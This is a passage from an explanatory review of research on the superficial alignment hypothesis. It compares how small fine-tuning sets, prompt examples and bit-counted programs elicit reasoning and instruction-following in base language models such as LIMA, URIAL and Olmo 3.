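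Li and colleagues have more direct evidence. They gave models several attempts at each Olympiad problem before fine-tuning and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With 2 to 16 attempts, the models did about as well as they did in one attempt after fine-tuning on 17,000 traces. Llama-3.1-8B solved less than a tenth of the problems in eight attempts, and it gained little from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mostly made these models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

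### Where small sets stop helping

To find out which AIME problems this kind of training makes solvable, Sun and colleagues sorted the 30 problems into four levels of difficulty and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different sets of traces by DeepSeek R1. On medium problems, accuracy rose from about 10 to about 90 percent with 500 to 1,000 long traces. It made no difference whether the traces were about algebra, geometry or another branch of mathematics. Short traces and traces by Gemini worked less well. For these problems, the model evidently learned a general way of working.

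Some of that jump comes from how the researchers defined the levels. They sorted the problems by how well existing models, including LIMO and a version of s1, had done on them, so a medium problem was roughly one that a model could solve after training on a small dataset.

Hard problems needed more data. Models trained on small sets solved about 25 percent of them, and accuracy rose slowly with the number of traces until it levelled off near 65 percent. One reason is that errors accumulate. If a solution needs several steps and the model succeeds at step i with probability sᵢ, then

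P(solution) = s₁ · s₂ · … · sₙ

assuming the steps are independent. For a geometry problem about a triangle in a circle, LIMO's success rates on four steps were 100, 87.5, 87.5 and 25 percent, which multiply to 19 percent. It solved the whole problem in one of eight attempts. QwQ-32B, which had much more training, including RL, succeeded at the last step 87.5 percent of the time and solved the problem in six of eight attempts. LIMO's traces had taught it to set up the problem like an expert, but it still made mistakes in carrying out the calculation.

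The base models may also have seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, a common test. The model completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer test, it completed none. Yang and colleagues improved this same model with ten examples and used MATH-500 as one of their tests, so some of what the examples brought out may have been remembered answers. Wu and colleagues did not test the 32-billion-parameter model behind s1 and LIMO. They also found that Qwen base models did much worse on these problems inside a chat template, so the template's markers can partly explain a low score before training.

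### Eight wrong sums before reinforcement learning

Developers often use SFT on solutions to prepare a model for RL, and this preparation may depend even less on the solutions' content. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested this with the base model OLMo-2-1B on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. They studied the model's mistakes in an early run and wrote software that inserts six common kinds of mistake into correct solutions, such as dividing instead of multiplying. It then recalculates every later step, so the damaged solution still reads smoothly.

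They varied the kind of mistake (six kinds), its position (first or last equation), what was wrong (the working, the final answer or both), and the share of damaged solutions (ten levels, from 10 to 100 percent). This gave 360 training sets, plus one with no damage. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts gave the right answer.

After SFT alone, the model trained on undamaged solutions had an accuracy of 43.61 percent, while models trained entirely on damaged solutions averaged 13.80 percent. RL on the original problems then raised accuracy to about 60 percent, regardless of which solutions the models had trained on. The worst of the 361 models finished within two percentage points of the one trained on undamaged solutions.

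The researchers also made much simpler demonstrations, which they call form-only traces. The wrong ones look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | What is 655 + 115? |
| Reasoning | The sum of 655 and 115 is <<655 + 115 = 26>>26. |
| Final answer | 26 |

The right answer is 770. Markers separate the three parts, and the double angle brackets copy the way GSM8K writes calculations. Eight of these were enough to prepare the model for RL:

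| SFT before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| Eight correct sums | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong sums | 69.30% |

Wrong sums are probably no better than right ones. Larger sets of correct sums did as well as the wrong ones, so the eight-point gap between the two sets of eight may be chance. The advantage of form-only sets over full solutions is more consistent, since nearly every form-only set beat all 361 GSM8K sets. Misra and colleagues suspect that thousands of detailed solutions tie the model to particular strategies and leave RL less room to explore. But the form-only sets were also much smaller, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of size and content.

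The way this kind of RL works helps explain why so little SFT is useful. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets an advantage

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight attempts are wrong, they get the same reward, so none has a positive advantage and the model learns nothing from them about how to solve the problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 8 percent for p = 0.01 and 83 percent for p = 0.2. A model that can often do the sums but rarely writes the answer where the scoring program looks for it would have a very low p, and a few examples of the layout could raise p a lot.

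Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches form and RL teaches reasoning, but their results from SFT alone don't fully fit that division. If SFT had taught only form, training on wrong solutions with the right form should not have lowered accuracy, yet it fell by 30 points. The model had also learned to make the mistakes, and RL then trained them away. The most harmful training sets had correct working followed by a wrong final answer, so models trained on them may have reasoned correctly and then written down a different number, which would explain part of the fall.

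This result comes from one small model on easy problems, and larger models may need even less preparation. When Misra and colleagues allowed 32 attempts instead of two, the model with no SFT solved 80.1 percent of the problems, and SFT added less than 10 percentage points. The scores also don't measure whether the written reasoning led to the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that RL can raise accuracy while the reasoning trace has little influence on the answer, and that SFT on a few traces from a stronger model can correct this.

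### When markers are not enough

An empty layout didn't help on a task that requires searching for a solution. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used RL to train two 3-billion-parameter base models, Qwen and Llama, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen reached about 60 percent accuracy and Llama only 30.

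Qwen already tended to check results and abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed these habits and fine-tuned Llama on them before RL. Llama then did as well as Qwen. It did equally well when all the solutions were wrong, as long as they showed the habits. But when the reasoning traces were empty or contained only filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 percent accuracy.

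The grade-school problems need only a few calculations in a row, which may be why three lines were enough for Misra and colleagues' model. In Countdown, the first combination a player tries is usually wrong, so a model that never goes back to try another rarely succeeds, and RL has few successes to reinforce. Llama also picked up the habits from further pretraining on mathematical web pages that showed them, and then improved through RL as much as Qwen.

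*Shape of Thought* (2025), a study of models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, found that models often learned more from model-written traces with wrong answers than from correct solutions written by people. Many steps in those traces were right, and their wording was closer to the model's own. Rewording the human solutions to suit the model improved results, but accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added more errors.

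### Learning more methods

More solutions can improve the results of SFT well beyond the first few hundred, which suggests that SFT teaches more than a way of working. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning, including science questions and planning. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8 percent. SFT on about 15,000 correct solutions, one for each problem, did worse than RL. SFT on about 138,000 solutions, as many as the model had produced during RL, did about as well as RL, even though some 98,000 of them had wrong answers.

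Another model labelled the methods in the solutions and found 138, most of them rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those sets used the rare methods more often and solved more problems with them. This is the best sign in these experiments that SFT can widen the range of methods a model uses. But the base model may already have known the rare methods, since many of the solutions came from an RL-trained version of the same model.

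The scores on other kinds of reasoning also partly measure format. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, one of the models trained on 15,000 solutions scored 1.1 percent. Random guessing would score about 10 percent, so the model must often have written its answer in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Hou and colleagues used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether larger models would need as many solutions.

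### What counts as format in a solution

Defining format as whatever stays the same when the facts change is too broad for mathematics, because a method also stays the same when the numbers in a problem change. A more useful test is whether a feature would suit almost any problem or depends on the particular problem.

Step markers and the place for the final answer suit any problem, and a model can learn them from eight examples of incorrect arithmetic. The order of the deductions is part of the method, even though it looks like layout, because it depends on the problem and shuffling it destroys the argument. The choice of approach, such as using coordinates for a geometry problem, is also part of the method.

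Habits such as checking a result fall between layout and skill. Like a layout, they suit almost any problem, and a model can learn them from wrong solutions. But they also affect which problems the model can solve, which is what people usually mean by a skill. If these habits count as format, learning format can explain most of the results from small training sets, but format then includes part of knowing how to reason.

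## How little training is enough, and what that shows

If a little training makes a model good at a task, and that training contained too little to teach the ability, the model must have had it already. Zhou and colleagues reasoned in the other direction. They predicted from the superficial alignment hypothesis that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model, and built LIMA to test this. LIMA's success supports the hypothesis but can't prove it, since a small set might also work because good demonstrations teach efficiently.

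*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes much further. It describes fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning samples as teaching a model to format an ability it already has, and concludes that no amount of later training can bring out a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. That conclusion doesn't follow, because even if 1,000 samples are too few to teach reasoning, two million demonstrations or a long run of RL might be enough.

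The argument therefore depends on how little training the model received and what it could do afterwards. Researchers have measured the amount of training by counting demonstrations, examples in a prompt, or bits.

### A thousand demonstrations

LIMA is the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA after SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, or about 750,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 300 prompts, most of them written by team members. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another system's and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better.

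The workers preferred LIMA's response or saw no significant difference in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations. The Alpaca comparison is the most useful for the argument because both models had the same pretraining and only SFT afterwards. But Alpaca's responses are shorter and plainer than LIMA's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of demonstrations.

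The 43 percent includes ties, and crowd workers judged GPT-4's response clearly better than LIMA's in the other 57 percent of comparisons. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred LIMA's response to its own 19 percent of the time. A tie means only that a crowd worker saw no significant difference, and such workers easily missed factual errors in the imitation models of the same period. Zhou and colleagues add that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often produced a weak response.

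A thousand demonstrations were enough to produce answers that people often liked about as much as those of the best systems of April 2023. The result is much weaker evidence about mathematics, programming or factual accuracy, which the workers did not score separately.

### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why so few demonstrations worked, Zhou and colleagues ran further experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They used at least 2,000 demonstrations because training this smaller model on 1,000 was less stable. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of five responses to each test prompt on a scale of 1 to 6.

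LIMA tested the effect of diversity by training one model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers, which cover many kinds of question, and another on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. As the paper acknowledges, the two sources also differ in other ways. For example, wikiHow texts are more than three times as long and read like articles.

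In a test of data quality, a model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than one trained on unfiltered answers. Besides removing bad answers, the filter selected for length and tone, so some of the gain may come from those.

To test the effect of quantity, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly doubled the number of filtered Stack Exchange answers in the training data, up to 16 times the starting number, but the score stayed flat. They conclude that more data helps little unless the prompts also become more varied.

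The grading scale limits what this plateau can show, because the top mark requires headings or lists. A model that learned its layout from the first 2,000 answers and then slowly became more accurate might gain very little on this scale. The plateau is therefore decent evidence that learning format takes few examples, but weak evidence about everything else. The comparison with GPT-4 did not use the scale, since the workers picked the better answer instead.

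### Three examples in a prompt

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so anything a model can do when prompted, it could in some sense already do before any fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues built URIAL to test how much a fixed prompt could achieve. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and contains a description of how the assistant should behave and three worked examples. The first example is a question about renewable energy, and the second asks how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. In the third, someone wants to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant sympathises, explains the ethical problem and suggests something more constructive.

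They scored answers to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 on six qualities. GPT-4 graded 800 ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, while ChatGPT graded the responses to 200 harmful requests for safety. The "plain examples" below are ordinary question-and-answer pairs without URIAL's styling:

| Model and method | Factuality | Safety | Average of all six | Words per answer |
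|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, no examples | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 | 162 |
| Llama-2-7b, plain examples | 3.56 | 1.97 | 3.18 | 87 |
| Llama-2-7b, URIAL | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 | 200 |
| Vicuna-7b (Llama-2-7b after SFT) | 4.33 | 4.60 | 4.46 | 185 |
| Mistral-7b, URIAL | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.63 | 186 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct (after SFT) | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.44 | 155 |

With Mistral, the prompt beat the official SFT version on every quality. This may be due as much to weaknesses in that SFT version as to the strength of prompting, since with Llama 2 the prompt came slightly behind Vicuna.

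The difference between plain examples and URIAL is larger, at 1.15 points. Safety accounts for about a third of it, unsurprisingly, since one of URIAL's three examples shows how to handle a harmful request. Without safety, the gap is still 0.92 points. Factuality rose by 0.6 points even though the prompt supplied almost no relevant facts. URIAL's answers were more than twice as long, so they could include more of what the model had learned, but a judge may also score an answer more leniently when it looks careful.

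The choice of examples made little difference. Mistral scored 4.64 with three other examples in the same style and 4.62 with eight. Lin and colleagues found that open models were weak at mathematics and programming with or without URIAL, and they suggest that such tasks may still need fine-tuning.

### Where the prompt falls short

Later tests were less favourable. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more base models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use for research. They used MT-Bench, in which a judge scores the answer to a question and then the answer to a follow-up, from 1 to 10. The tuned models are the companies' own, and most had later training as well as SFT:

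| Model | URIAL, first answer | Tuned, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version on first answers only for Llama-2-70B and the first Mistral, which Lin and colleagues had originally tested. On follow-ups it lost every time, often badly, partly because each of its examples contains a single exchange. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

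They also found that the three examples in URIAL's prompt contribute less than they seem to. URIAL's software always picks the most probable token and penalises repetition. With those settings and no examples, a later Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 for the full prompt. This weakens the case for the examples, but it arguably strengthens the case that the base model could already answer. One of the hand-written rules in the earlier experiment by Hewitt and colleagues also penalised repetition. The tuned Mistral wrote good answers under a much wider range of settings than the base model did.

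The examples contribute more than style. Removing the questions and keeping only the answers made little difference with URIAL's three examples, but pairing each answer with the wrong question did a lot of harm. In a prompt with six examples, the mismatch cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13. The model apparently learns from mismatched pairs that an answer need not fit its question. Wrong answers from the same category as the question, such as the solution to a different programming problem, did less damage than answers from unrelated categories.

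Adding more examples helped at first, then stopped helping somewhere between 10 and 30. Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding more. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept a good one, and repeated the search for a fifth and sixth. Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score for first answers rose from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version. Some of this gain may be specific to MT-Bench, because the search used MT-Bench scores to choose the examples, but the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval also rose, from 7.28 to 8.19 percent.

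The final experiment compared prompting and SFT on the same demonstrations. On first answers, Mistral did about equally well with either method up to 50 demonstrations, and better with SFT beyond that. Llama-3.1-8B did better with prompting at 3 to 30 demonstrations, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match it. On follow-ups, SFT was clearly better for both models, while prompting left them worse than the base model with no examples. Every demonstration had only one exchange, but fine-tuning on them still improved follow-ups, so it had changed the models more generally than prompting did.

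### Counting the bits

Demonstrations and prompt examples are awkward to compare, because one demonstration may be a sentence and another an essay. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure both in bits. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on task T ≥ δ }

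C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P, given the model θ, ≥ δ }

T is the task, δ is the required score, and P is a program. In the second line, the program can use the model's weights θ without counting them towards its length. The difference between the two complexities is the information that the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model and simple with one.

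Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Some contain a prompt, some contain demonstrations and train the model on them, and others contain the weights of a small adapter. A program's length includes its Python script, but not standard software libraries or the work that went into finding the program.

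They compress prompts and demonstrations with the model itself. A token to which the model gives probability p then takes

−log₂ p bits

In the earlier museum example, the city had a probability of 0.85 and would take 0.2 bits, while the founder's name, at 0.001, would take 10 bits. Text that is already likely under the model takes almost no bits, so the measure counts roughly what the program adds to the model.

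Three models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the grade-school problems in GSM8K before any adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent. The shortest programs were generally prompts, and the script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If this program was a prompt, only 654 bits remained for the examples, which is enough for about 65 unfamiliar names at 10 bits each but too little to teach the model arithmetic. English-to-French translation gave a similar result. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a score based on shared runs of words.

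Higher scores required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4 percent on GSM8K with about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), roughly 275 times the length for six more percentage points. Even the longest programs scored only slightly higher. All three models needed slightly more than 10 million bits to reach their best scores on the layout requirements in IFEval.

If encoding LIMA's demonstrations with the base model took about 2 bits per token, their 750,000 tokens would come to 1.5 million bits, or just under 190 kilobytes. By comparison, the first stage of Olmo 3's pretraining used about 24 terabytes of data.

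These figures are upper limits, because a shorter program than the one found might also work. A task's complexity without a model is even harder to estimate, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not measure how much information a model contains about a task. Instead, they chose tasks that are plausibly complex.

Length also doesn't show whether an instruction concerns format or skill. "Show your working" and "carry the one" are both three words long, but the first is about layout and the second is part of a method. The small programs are good evidence that adapting the models took little information, but not of what kind of information it was.

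### Shorter programs after post-training

The same measure gives a fairly exact meaning to the idea that later training "unlocks" abilities. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared untrained, pretrained and fully trained versions of Olmo3-7B and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. No program they tried got the untrained Olmo above 1.1 percent on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best program got it to 67.6 percent and was 5 million bits long. Once the models had finished all their later training, programs of about 10,000 bits did nearly as well as longer ones.

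For the pretrained SmolLM3, the best result on GSM8K took a program of 50 billion bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the whole model, so the program must have stored a complete set of new weights. This figure is probably a very loose upper limit, because a program that stored the training data and repeated the training should arrive at the same weights, and the data took up only about 30 million bits by the same measure.

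Later training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3 went from 58.4 to 82.8 percent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent on IFEval. So the later training either added something to the model or made available something none of the programs had reached.

Not all of this change came from SFT and RL. The pretrained versions were saved at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and SmolLM3 was trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before its later training began. That later training also included material made for both tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other tasks to check the influence of this material.

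### Style levels off, accuracy keeps rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, had already objected that a few examples are enough only when researchers look at style. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 demonstrations of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that take several steps. Accuracy followed a power law in the number of demonstrations D:

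accuracy ≈ a · D^(1/b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the task. If b were 5, for example, ten times as many demonstrations would multiply accuracy by about 1.6, whether the number rose from 100 to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000. The rule must fail eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, but the experiments showed no sudden plateau after the first few hundred examples.

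To separate style from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the mistakes of Llama 3 models trained on none, 100, 1,000 or all 7,500 of the examples. Each solution was supposed to ask and answer a series of smaller questions before giving the result. Errors in following this layout stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full set. They also report that total mistakes in mathematics tracked reasoning errors more closely than layout errors, with r² values of 0.98 and 0.93. The separate trends are more convincing evidence, since that difference means little with so few training sizes.

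They then trained Llama-3-8B on LIMA's data and compared it with the same model trained on 1,000 examples of the task itself:

| Measure | LIMA's demonstrations | 1,000 task examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Mathematics, judge's preference | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions, correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions, judge's preference | 20% | 57% |

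The model trained on LIMA's data got most of the math problems wrong, yet GPT-4o, using the same comparison prompt as the original LIMA study, nearly always preferred its answers. Preferences can therefore be badly misleading when answers are simply right or wrong, though this doesn't overturn the result with human workers on everyday requests.

The accuracy gap is weaker evidence about the hypothesis itself, because task examples also teach a model to write out calculations and put the result where the scoring program reads it. The experiments with ten solutions showed how much this can affect the score. The continued improvement after 100 examples is harder to explain by formatting alone.

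### New facts and how models use them

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the claim that a model is limited to knowledge from pretraining. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. One event was that Miley Cyrus had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. A direct question asks for the artist, and a two-step question asks for the artist's father. They supplied the new facts by fine-tuning or in the prompt, both to the base model and to a version they had first trained on older multi-step questions. Out of 100 two-step questions, the models answered:

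| New facts supplied | Base model | Trained on multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 27 |
| By fine-tuning | 37 | 55 |
| In the prompt | 34 | 71 |

They conclude that training on reasoning helps a model both absorb new knowledge and use it. The results support the claim about using knowledge well. With the facts in the prompt, the base model gained 22 points and the reasoning-trained model gained 44. But when the models learned the facts through fine-tuning, they gained 25 and 28 points, so most of the reasoning-trained model's lead existed before the fine-tuning. Its higher score on the direct questions, 81 against 65, is also little evidence that it absorbs knowledge better, because the fine-tuning had used those same questions.

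The experiment shows that later training can add a fact that a model then uses to answer a new question. This contradicts the hypothesis as Raghavendra and colleagues state it, that all knowledge comes from pretraining. But Zhou and colleagues had written that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, which is consistent with a model learning a hundred news events afterward.

### The 2026 reply

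Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that a few examples need not bring a model to its best possible score. Their definition includes the target score δ, and some tasks may require very little information to reach a modest target but a great deal to reach a high one. Their results on grade-school mathematics fit this, since the first few thousand bits produced a large gain and the next million a small one.

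They respond similarly to Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which retraining the output layer recovered only about half of the improvement in mathematics. In their own tests, retraining that layer gave neither short programs nor high scores, so they see no reason to use it to define what counts as superficial.

The reply reconciles the measurements by changing the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues made a claim about where knowledge comes from and what later training teaches. Vergara-Browne and colleagues claim only that many tasks become much simpler once a program can use a pretrained model. They deliberately set no maximum program length or minimum score for a task to count as an example, which makes their version easier to measure and harder to refute.

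A rising accuracy curve also doesn't show what the later demonstrations teach. Raghavendra and colleagues allow that a model may either improve its reasoning or "learn to apply it effectively", and either could raise accuracy. The tests with several attempts per problem suggest that much of the gain in competition mathematics comes from greater reliability, at least for models with strong mathematical pretraining.

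### Demonstrations inside pretraining

The argument depends on the base model not having already had this kind of training, but recent models often have. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the 100-billion-token stage near the end of Olmo 3's base training included 1.1 billion tokens from the SFT data of an earlier assistant, Tülu 3, which is nearly 1,500 times the size of LIMA's training set. Another 5 billion tokens came from Flan, a large collection of academic tasks rewritten as instructions, and more than 6 percent of the mix was reasoning traces written by other models.

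According to *Zamba* (2024), MiniCPM gave the first detailed public description of a final pretraining phase on high-quality data that included instructions, though others may have used such a phase without disclosing it. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists Flan among the data used in the equivalent stage for OLMo 2.

Developers add instruction data to pretraining partly because it makes SFT easier. *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) reports that moving much of the instruction data into the end of pretraining reduced how much instruction tuning was needed later. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish models, describes adding instructions and answers as plain text, without a chat template. Instruction models built on the resulting base models performed much better than those built on base models without this phase. A small SFT set may be enough for such a model because it has already trained on a much larger set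 of instructions and answers.

Some base models already behave as if they had been through SFT. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no template or examples. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question, while DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often and seemed to be an almost pure text predictor. On five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 percent when given only the question and 23.8 percent when also given four worked examples. Liu and colleagues suspect its pretraining included questions joined directly to their answers. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why RL without correct answers worked on Qwen2.5 base models and failed on Llama 3.

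Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also the model that improved so much after training on ten solutions. Those solutions may have worked so well because its earlier training data included many like them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this kind of uncertainty about base models a substantial confounding variable in much early research on RL with Qwen models.

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) searched for openings that made a base model's repeated answers to the same problem agree, then forced every response to start that way. For Olmo-3-7B, the best opening was a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". It raised accuracy on the MATH-500 test from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for a version trained with reinforcement learning. The model already gave this opening a probability of about 0.14, so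 specifying it takes only about three bits of information.

This seems like an ideal case for the argument because three bits can't teach mathematics, but "Okay" also begins 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning traces in the last part of Olmo 3's base training. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. Starting a response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2 percent accuracy, up from 2.4 percent with the original data. In another version, they also attached "Okay" to short lists of questions. When a response started with "Okay", this model wrote a new question, and its accuracy fell to 0.2 percent.

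The ability was in the base model, as the argument says, but it was so easy to elicit partly because the model had seen demonstrations of reasoning, which developers might equally have used for SFT. Those demonstrations aren't the only reason, since "Okay" already helped somewhat before the model saw them. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because its training data differed.

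Older results are less exposed to this problem. LIMA started from a LLaMA model released before the practice became common, although its web data could still have included many questions and answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used Olmo 3 checkpoints from before the model received its instruction data, and short programs still produced large gains.
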